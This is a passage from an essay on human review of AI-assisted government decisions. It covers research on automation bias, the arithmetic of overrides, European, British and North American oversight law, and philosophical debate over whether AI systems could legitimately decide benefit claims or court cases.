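In these experiments, people did not trust a computer more than an expert, but this does not show that they check either one enough. A survey participant reading about one teacher is also in a very different position from a counsellor with 60 interviews in a day.

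Other experiments measure the harm from bad advice directly. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, published in 2024, had participants judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. An agency could therefore ask officials to record a provisional decision before showing them the program's. But this would save hardly any work, since officials would still have to decide every case.

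Reviewers may also be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in cluttered images, as airport screeners do. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If checking benefit files works in a similar way, which nobody has established, reviewers would miss a larger share of a program's errors as the program improved.

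### Reviewing what a language model writes

Language models give a reviewer fluent reasons as well as an answer, which can make mistakes harder to see. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and were free to ignore the suggestions.

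The trial was small and concerned medicine, but it is relevant to the standard remedy for automation bias, training reviewers. The reviewers in the trial had expert knowledge and more training than most benefit officials are likely to get, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson and colleagues, tested whether reviewers would notice discrimination. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with recommendations from simulated AI systems whose racial preferences imitated those found in real models. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI was biased, they favoured the same group it did, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. Each recommendation may have looked reasonable by itself, because a preference for one group appears only across many cases and a reviewer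 sees one case at a time.

How an agency organises the review also affects how well reviewers catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error, and this extra work made them less engaged and more inclined to accept wrong suggestions. Requiring officials to justify every override is meant to prevent unjustified overrides, but it probably also suppresses some that would have been right. In the same experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

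Even attentive officials may use a prediction for something other than its intended purpose. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, so that they would direct more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The predictions changed the caseworkers' beliefs and how they spent their effort, but not in the way intended. Because the experiment involved real caseworkers, it deserves more weight than a survey. It suggests a failure that could be missed by checking only whether officials accept or reject the program's output.

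### When overrides make decisions worse

Defenders of automation object that overriding a good system often replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The arithmetic is on their side more often than one might expect. Let e be the share of the system's results that are wrong, h the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

Error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

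Review reduces errors only if e × h is greater than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 (5%) wrong. A reviewer corrects 300 (60%) of these errors but also changes 380 (4%) of the 9,500 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises from 500 to 580. If the system had got 20% of the claims wrong, the same reviewer would have reduced the errors from 2,000 to 1,120. Human review helps most when the system makes many errors, and it improves a very accurate system only if the reviewer rarely changes correct decisions.

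*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better. An average for all judges would hide that some people can supervise the tool, though most cannot. An agency that recorded its officials' overrides could find out which of them can.

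*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments from across fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI alone, presumably because they could tell when to trust it.

Overrides can also bring back the bias that automation was supposed to remove, as happened in some of the Virginia courts that used risk scores. But there is strong evidence from Allegheny County's child-neglect tool that overrides can also correct errors and reduce racial disparities. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a technical fault that had caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about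 the fault and some overrides required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, which staff decisions reduced to 9%.

The staff in Allegheny had information that the score left out, such as what the caller had said, while Polish counsellors had five minutes and a list of set answers. Reviewers can add little if they have only the information the program used, so this difference probably explains more than any general human tendency to trust or distrust computers.

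Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. In the example of the 10,000 claims, most people would accept 80 more errors in total if the reviewer had prevented 300 wrongful refusals and the new errors were all small overpayments. An agency can favour this trade-off by letting officials override refusals but not approvals, though the cost to the budget should be estimated first.

### The line between automated and assisted decisions

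European law protects people most strongly when no person makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A government can still automate such decisions if legislation authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.

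As under Germany's section 35a, adding an official to the process may take a decision outside these rules. European data protection regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that a token gesture does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Judges have sometimes examined whether the human involvement was more than a formality. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement in dismissing drivers for suspected fraud to be much more than symbolic.

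The Court of Justice of the European Union went further that December in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had no way under these rules to learn how the score was calculated, because the lender did not know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

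Applied to government, the ruling could reach many systems that officially only advise. Counsellors who accept a profile at least 96 times in 100 seem to draw strongly on it. Later the same month, Austria's highest administrative court applied *SCHUFA* to a model that the public employment service had built to sort job seekers. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far counsellors' decisions depended on the model. That is a better question than whether a person was present, but answering it requires override records that many agencies do not keep. A high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since officials might examine every case properly and usually agree with the model.

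In Britain, by contrast, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with provisions that allow most solely automated decisions, with stricter conditions if they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, sets out the safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists them as the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

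These rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome. If a program alone refuses the Universal Credit claim of the man with the disputed savings, he gets all four. If an official reads the program's recommendation, glances through the file and agrees, the man may get none of them under Article 22C, although he keeps his ordinary right to appeal to a tribunal. He probably can't tell which happened, but the department can, and it has a reason to describe the official's glance as meaningful involvement. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court decided it after Brexit.

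Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a private member's bill in the UK Parliament that covers algorithmic systems as well as automated ones. The *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* would require public authorities to assess the impact of these systems and to meet transparency standards for them.

### A duty to check the system

Huq argues that existing law already does part of this job. The argument starts from *Tameside*, a 1970s case about grammar schools. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them, so it had to select pupils within a few months. The education secretary thought it could not do this in time, especially as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock held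 that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

An official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation may be in much the same position. Like the teachers' threat, the program's recommendation to refuse is relevant but not enough to decide the case. On Huq's account, reasonable inquiry must cover both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is enough depends on the legislation and on how much weight the official gives the output.

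Suppose a program estimates claimants' incomes, and the department has tested it only on employees. A self-employed childminder applies, and the program recommends refusing her. An official could check every figure in her file and still not learn that nobody knows how well the program works for self-employed people. The official cannot run such tests, but the department can, and it could attach a page to each recommendation stating which groups the tests covered, how often the program was wrong and what it does not take into account.

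The courts have so far applied the *Tameside* duty leniently. They leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to look into, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about reliability can become so central that deciding without it is irrational. The courts also hold that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information, which would make the duty strongest in cases like the nine-year-old's care hours.

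This is an argument about how judges should apply the duty, and they have not yet made it a rule for AI. Someone would also have to bring a judicial review, which costs far more than most benefit claims are worth. But a department that expected to lose one such case might start giving its officials error rates in all the others, which would help people who never go to court.

### Three sets of oversight rules

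Canada, the EU and the United States have written different rules on when a person must be involved in government decisions that use AI.

| | Systems covered | What people must be able to do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Systems at impact levels III and IV, with high or very high impact that is hard or impossible to reverse | Make the final decision | Now |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, including eligibility for public benefits | Understand the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system | 2 December 2027; August 2030 for systems public authorities already use |
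| United States | "High-impact" uses, where the output is the principal basis for a decision | Oversee the system with suitable training, and review decisions on appeal where appropriate | Federal agencies had until April 2026 to comply |

Canada's directive makes the amount of human involvement depend on the stakes. An agency's answers to a questionnaire about its system determine a level from I to IV. At the two lower levels, where effects are moderate at most and usually reversible, the system may decide alone. This concentrates officials' time where a mistake would do most harm. But the agency fills in the questionnaire itself, and if it wants to avoid paying for reviewers, it has a reason to describe the effects as reversible. Even a mistake that the agency can easily correct may harm the claimant. A wrongful refusal of C$200, for example, could leave her unable to pay her rent that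 month.

The EU's rules are more specific about oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they set no minimum time per case and do not require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Awareness of automation bias also seems a weak safeguard, since doctors with 20 hours of training still followed planted mistakes.

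American federal agencies must train operators of high-impact systems, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. These requirements apply only when a system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, so an advisory risk score could be exempt from them but face strict rules in Canada.

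Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that they all relied on the untested assumption that people can supervise algorithms. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't. The promise of human review can also make it easier to introduce a system that should not be used, because officials can answer complaints about its quality by pointing to the reviewer. If the system then fails, the reviewer takes the blame despite having had little control over it, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

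Some later evidence, notably from Allegheny County, is more favourable to reviewers than Green's assessment was. But it supports his main proposal, that before adopting a system, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In Poland, a trial with planted errors would have shown within weeks how many wrong profiles counsellors caught in a five-minute interview.

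### Appeals and random checks

An agency could instead let the system decide and have a person review only contested cases. This gives the reviewer time and usually new information, such as a letter from the cleaner's employer about the bus fares. It also avoids the boredom of approving thousands of correct results. But as Robodebt showed, individual appeals can leave most of a system's errors uncorrected. An official who sees the program's result before the evidence may also repeat some of the original error.

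Random checks find errors that nobody complains about. Suppose a program decides 200,000 claims a year, and the agency has 500 hours of staff time for review. Reviewing every claim would leave nine seconds for each, only enough time to click a button. Officials could instead spend half an hour on each of 1,000 randomly chosen claims, deciding them afresh without seeing the program's answer. If the program is wrong in 3% of cases, they should find about 30 errors, and the agency could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 2% and 4%.

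The officials decide before they see the program's answer, so comparing the two sets of decisions tests the program without exposing the officials to automation bias. When an official and the program disagree, someone still has to work out which was right, because evidence from bail courts suggests it will often be the program.

A random sample does almost nothing for the individual claimant. About 6,000 of the 200,000 decisions would be wrong, and the sample would find 30 of them. To find others, the agency would have to look for what those 30 had in common, such as repaid expenses counted as income, and then search the rest of its records for the same mistake, which it could do without waiting for anyone to appeal. The sample is a poor substitute for someone with enough time to read the file in a case like the nine-year-old's care hours, where two careful officials might disagree and there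 may be no pattern to search for.

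## Whether better decisions could replace accountability

Blind checks will sometimes show that the program was right and the official wrong. If that keeps happening, it becomes hard to justify having the official decide at all. People value reasons, hearings and the threat of dismissal partly because these help prevent bad decisions. A system that made fewer bad decisions might give people much of what they wanted from accountability, at lower cost.

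### The case for handing decisions over

Human decision-makers disagree far more than the law can justify. In Miami, one immigration judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. This is an extreme example, and differences between the cases may explain part of any such gap. But in 2016, the Government Accountability Office adjusted for many of those differences and still estimated that the chance of asylum for a typical applicant fighting deportation would vary by 57 percentage points depending on the judge.

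Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge removed that doubt in 1974 by giving the same files to 50 federal judges in and around New York. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposed sentences ran from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a fine of US$65,000.

People also wait a long time for decisions. The backlog in American immigration courts passed three million cases in 2023, and an asylum seeker who waits years for a hearing may spend that time apart from their children. Some officials are biased, like the Virginia judges who more readily overlooked a high risk score when the defendant was white. And officials rarely have to defend a particular decision, because most people who lose don't appeal.

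Suppose officials wrongly refuse benefits to 6% of 100,000 eligible claimants, and an AI system would wrongly refuse 3%. Keeping the officials means wrongly refusing 3,000 more people. Anyone who defends this on grounds of accountability has to explain what those people get in return. The right to question an official is of little use to someone whose claim the system would have approved.

Inconsistency alone doesn't prove that governments need AI, because rules can also make decisions consistent. The United States responded to studies like Partridge and Eldridge's with sentencing guidelines. But rules achieve consistency by excluding any fact they don't cover, such as a mother's bad back. A system that could read the whole file and still treat like cases alike would be better than either the rules or the judges.

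### Judging a judge by its opinions

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argued that we should assess an AI judge by its output rather than by how it produces that output. He proposed a test named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to match the best judge in the country, because most people's cases aren't decided by that judge.

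Volokh would judge an AI's rulings on law by how persuasive they are. The program would write a persuasive opinion for each possible result and adopt the most persuasive one. If the expert panel finds the argument for that result convincing, he reasons, the experts have in effect concluded that the result is correct. Courts could first use the program to draft opinions for judges, then let it decide cases if judges consistently adopted its drafts. Volokh attaches conditions, especially protection against hacking, and accepts that the United States would probably have to amend its federal and state constitutions.

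In 2019 this was a thought experiment because no program could write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity, but current models can. In a blind comparison by Salinas et al. (2026), law professors preferred the answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to students' questions over those of human instructors about 76% of the time. This comparison is close to the one Volokh had in mind, although answering students' questions is a different task from judging cases. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) reports that the best model scored 88.56% in October 2026 on LegalBench, a broad set of legal reasoning tasks.

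Evidence of weak performance goes out of date quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. All three scored between 70 and 74 on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90, and their legal reasoning was much worse. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and differed from people's. These were fair warnings to any court considering those models. But newer models have replaced GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which took the Polish exam, and a general objection to AI judges has to hold even for a system that performs well.

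Persuasion is a doubtful criterion even for such a system. A good advocate can make the weaker side look stronger, which is one reason courts hear both. Volokh's program drafts an opinion for each side but also picks the winner, so a panel that reads only the winning opinion never sees the best reply to it. A court could fix that by publishing the losing draft too. A well-written opinion also can't establish disputed facts, such as whether A$90 of the Adelaide cleaner's pay was a refund of bus fares, which her case depends on. Volokh proposes a different test for disputed facts.

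Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge would be undesirable in principle, even if it accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, because its answers would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This matters in practice in unusual cases, where a pattern that held in old judgments may no longer track anything relevant to the decision. In ordinary cases, it is harder to say what a litigant loses because of how the program reached its decision, if she receives the benefit the law gives her and a reason she can check.

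### Cases that human judges had already decided

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested language models on cases that other researchers had already put to human judges. The first came from *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), in which 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. The judges were influenced by the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, rather than by precedent. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more.

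Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like a judge, for instance by asking how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but none of their attempts worked. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

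*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, suggests that this formalism is built into the model's architecture. The failure of prompts to change it in one model can't show that, since a developer could presumably train a model to give sympathy more weight.

The follow-up used a road accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters*. The judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which affected whether the victim's damages were capped. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had a looser standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions. An earlier version of the study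 noted that many judges gave full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges with the looser standard tended to decide as if they had the fixed rule.

*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's follow-up, tested newer models on the problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. "Correct" here means consistent with a straightforward reading of the law, and Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from that reading may be using the discretion a standard allows.

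Posner treats AI's resemblance to law students as a reason not to have AI judges. He argues that experienced judges know when a rule would produce an injustice, and in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This assumes that the judges were wiser than the students where the two groups differed. They may have been, but the war crimes experiment varied facts about the defendant that had no legal relevance, and a judge who treats likeable defendants better is not obviously showing wisdom. The second experiment found no effect of sympathy on the judges, so it is unclear how general the first finding was.

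Whether stricter application of the law is an improvement depends on what the law leaves open. A system asked to apply Australia's benefits legislation, and not just to average income, would have refused to treat averaged income as proof of a debt if it had been as strict as GPT-5 was with choice-of-law rules. But when legislation provides for "reasonable and necessary" support, a strict reader still has to decide whether that means five hours of care or seven.

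*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's answers with those of 26 models on 25 questions about whether conduct was legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less. The models also sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and they favoured the government and corporations more than people did. That last tendency is a concern in benefit claims, where the government is always a party.

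### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

If a machine can decide at least as well as an official, people may have no good claim to a decision by the official. Aziz Huq, who also argued that officials have a duty to check a system, considered four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the whole population, each person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machines don't reason enough about the individual, and harm to people outside the case. He concluded that none supports such a right, and that people should instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

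According to *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, Huq accepts that automated systems have flaws but thinks the remedy is better machines, unless there is reason to believe machine errors are harder to correct than human ones. He also concedes that people may make some decisions better than algorithms can.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* applies the idea to appeals. In its example, an algorithm grades pupils, and most of the objections come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If human reviewers give in to some of these parents, the appeals will add errors. The essay concludes that review should cover the whole system's performance as well as single cases. The danger is real, but the example depends on who appeals, and with Robodebt the problem was that too few people did.

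Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human flaws do not imply that machines must be better. In their view, automated decisions rely too much on what can be put into numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. They also argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. The argument about numbers is stronger against a risk score than against a language model that can read a doctor's letter.

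A right to a well-calibrated system is also difficult for one person to enforce. The cleaner can show that her bus fares are not income, but to show that a program is badly calibrated she would need the results of thousands of other people's claims, which the agency has. In practice an auditor or a campaign group would have to enforce the right for her.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a theory that seems to favour the better decision-maker. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that authority is legitimate when it serves the people subject to it. His "service conception" has three parts:

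1. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Raz calls this the dependence thesis.
2. The normal way to show that it has authority over someone is to show that this person would act on those reasons better by following the directives than by trying to work out the answer alone. This is the normal justification thesis.
3. A legitimate directive replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons, and is not just one more consideration to add to them. This is the pre-emption thesis.

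People already have reason to pay a fair share of tax towards hospitals and roads, for example, but nobody can work out that share alone. A competent tax authority calculates it, and people who pay the bill do what they already had reason to do. If they each adjusted the bill to match their own idea of fairness, they would lose the benefit of having an authority.

Raz was writing about people and institutions, but the second thesis doesn't require an authority to be human. A benefit decision is mainly an instruction to the agency's own staff to pay or refuse, so the person subject to the system's authority would be an official. Suppose her error rate is 6%, the system's is 3%, and she can't tell which of its results are wrong. If she always follows the system, she will be wrong in 3% of cases, but each time she reopens the question, she risks bringing back her own mistakes. By Raz's reasoning,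 the system has authority over her in these cases, and she ought to stop weighing the evidence herself. A reasonable official should therefore sometimes act in a way that looks very like automation bias.

Raz's own qualifications limit this conclusion. A directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was supposed to take into account, so if the cleaner's employer sends a letter about the bus fares after the system has run, the official must still read it. Raz also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the mistake is clear because anyone can see it without redoing the sum. Raz left open whether clearly mistaken directives are binding. If they are not, an official may set aside a refusal that plainly concerns a different person with the same name, even though she should defer to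 the system on harder questions.

Authority in Raz's sense can also vary from one kind of case to another. A system may have it for employees' claims but lack it for a self-employed childminder's, because nobody has tested the system on people like her. Raz also held, in work from the 1980s, that a binding directive must be, or at least present itself as, someone's view of how people ought to act. A statistical model's score is not anyone's view, though the agency could adopt it as its own. The authority would then belong to the agency, which would be using the model as a good instrument. The law already treats a minister's computer in roughly this way.

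### Disputed standards of "better"

Raz's second thesis requires a standard for judging how well someone acts on reasons. The cleaner's case has one, because the Act sets an income limit and her income is a fact. Many public decisions have no such standard, and different AI systems apply different standards to them.

*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. Given the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Economists have long defended such breaches as efficient, while others think people should keep their promises anyway. An agency that replaced one supplier's model with another's could change its position on this question without noticing that people disagree about it.

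Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar split over moral dilemmas. Four models agreed that a bystander should divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Claude was very reluctant to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, or to sacrifice one patient to save five, while the other three were fairly willing.

Even a simple count of errors involves a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. A claimant and a finance minister could reasonably disagree about how many overpayments are acceptable to avoid one wrongful refusal, and more testing won't settle that disagreement. Somebody has to choose, and a system's accuracy does not give it or its designers the right to do so.

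### Being right and being entitled to decide

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) follows Lazar in separating three questions about power: who may hold it, how they should use it, and what they may use it for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power should be used, whereas legitimacy concerns who may hold it. Stone and Mittelstadt think that much of the writing on automated decisions confuses these two questions.

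They illustrate the difference with a friend who spends impulsively. Even if you care about your friend and would manage their finances better than they do, you are not entitled to take them over. Raz later added a condition that answers cases like this. It limits authority to matters where getting the decision right is more important than deciding for oneself. That usually excludes how people spend their wages, but it includes whether someone is entitled to a benefit, because nobody thinks claimants should decide their own claims. The example is therefore a weaker objection to Raz than it first appears, but it leaves open which of several capable bodies should decide.

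The philosopher David Estlund put the general objection this way, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a democracy, citizens are supposed to have an equal say in who governs them. If designers got power because their system was accurate, they would have more say than other citizens, without anyone having given it to them.

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) builds on Estlund's work. Danaher grants that public decisions can be better or worse by standards that don't depend on how they were made, and that algorithms may come to meet those standards better than people do, which creates pressure to rely on them. But legitimacy also requires that people can take part in public decisions and understand them, and Danaher fears that the most capable systems would make both difficult. Refusing to use those systems would mean accepting worse results. He is doubtful about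 human review and other ways of keeping people involved, which is why he calls algocracy a threat and not just a problem to solve. Volkov replies that algorithms owe us nothing, and questions whether opacity itself makes a decision illegitimate.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful. They favour democratic authorisation, in which elected legislatures and regulators decide who may use a system and within what limits, and experts handle the technical details. On this view, a parliament can make an accurate system legitimate by authorising it properly, but it should not leave the important choices in a supplier's settings and call them technical. Stone and Mittelstadt reject consent as a basis for most important systems, because a claimant can't take her claim to another benefits agency. They also doubt that a government can justify every choice of error rate with reasons that all reasonable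 people would accept.

The equality argument also counts against some human officials. No voter chose to have the two Miami judges treat Colombians so differently, and an election could not easily change that. If Parliament set the standard that an AI system applies, and could change it, citizens might have more equal influence over their treatment than when their treatment depends on which official is on duty.

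People may not care much about accountability if the results are good. In an experiment Engel describes, students earned money, paid a 30% tax towards charities, and could pay extra to influence which charity received it. They paid more for more influence, and most believed that the others would back charities they themselves found acceptable. The researchers concluded that the students wanted influence mainly to steer the money, rather than to take part in a democratic decision. An agency with an accurate system might therefore find that the public is content. Stone and Mittelstadt would say that public approval does not make an institution legitimate, because people can approve of an institution they know too little about, as many did with Enron before the facts came out.

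### Half the errors, all on one group

The arguments lead to different conclusions when the system is better on average but worse for some people. In the earlier example, 10,000 of the 100,000 eligible claimants might have identity documents from abroad. Officials wrongly refuse 6% of claimants, whichever documents they have. The system halves the number of wrongful refusals, but all the remaining ones fall on those 10,000 people, and nobody can explain why.

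| Who decides | People with foreign documents wrongly refused | Others wrongly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| System | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Officials for foreign documents, system for the rest | 600 | 0 | 600 |

A person with foreign documents now has a 30% chance of a wrongful refusal, up from 6%, so the accuracy argument counts against using the system on her. Raz's test applies person by person, and an official does better in her case, so the system has no authority over her. The system also breaches the right Huq proposes, because it is badly calibrated for people like her. The last row of the table shows that an agency interested only in accuracy would split the work between the system and officials. It might not be allowed to, because sorting people by where their documents come from is close to sorting them by nationality, and people in the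 officials' queue would wait longer.

Volokh's contest would probably miss the fault. In ten randomly chosen eligible cases, the system has about a 74% chance of making no mistakes (0.97 to the power of 10), and the panel might accept a wrongful refusal if the opinion is persuasive. A larger test with separate results for each group would easily reveal the fault.

Suppose the agency can't separate the cases and must choose one decision-maker for everyone. The system then spares 5,400 people and harms an extra 2,400. Someone who counts only the total will choose the system, but the 2,400 can ask why they should be harmed so that everyone else is treated better. Halving the error rate is a weak answer to them. Authorisation by parliament doesn't fully answer them either, because nine voters in ten gain from the system. The answer would change if officials had been wrongly refusing 40% of people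 with foreign documents, because the system would then be an improvement for that group too. The fair comparison is therefore always with what the same people get now.

The lack of an explanation is only part of the objection, but it makes all this worse because the agency will struggle to fix a fault it can't find.

If the system's reasons became checkable, each refusal would list findings that people could compare with the file and the law. Officials might then read a few hundred refusals and see "no earnings record" on files that contain payslips, because the system has been overlooking payslips in foreign formats. A refused claimant could point to hers, and the agency could search for every refusal with the same finding. Once engineers fixed the fault, the group's error rate might fall below what officials ever achieved. The objections about unequal harm and secrecy would then no longer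 apply. It would still matter who authorised the system, and someone would still have to order the back payments, but those 10,000 people would no longer have a reason to prefer the officials' accuracy.

Checking might instead show that the refusals come from a requirement, written into the system's instructions, for two years of domestic earnings records. Better engineering can't fix that, because the system is following its instructions. If the requirement has no basis in the legislation, a tribunal can strike down the refusals. If Parliament enacted it, the 3,000 were never legally eligible and the system's error rate is zero. People with foreign documents would then have to persuade the other nine-tenths of claimants, or a constitutional court, that the law is unfair.
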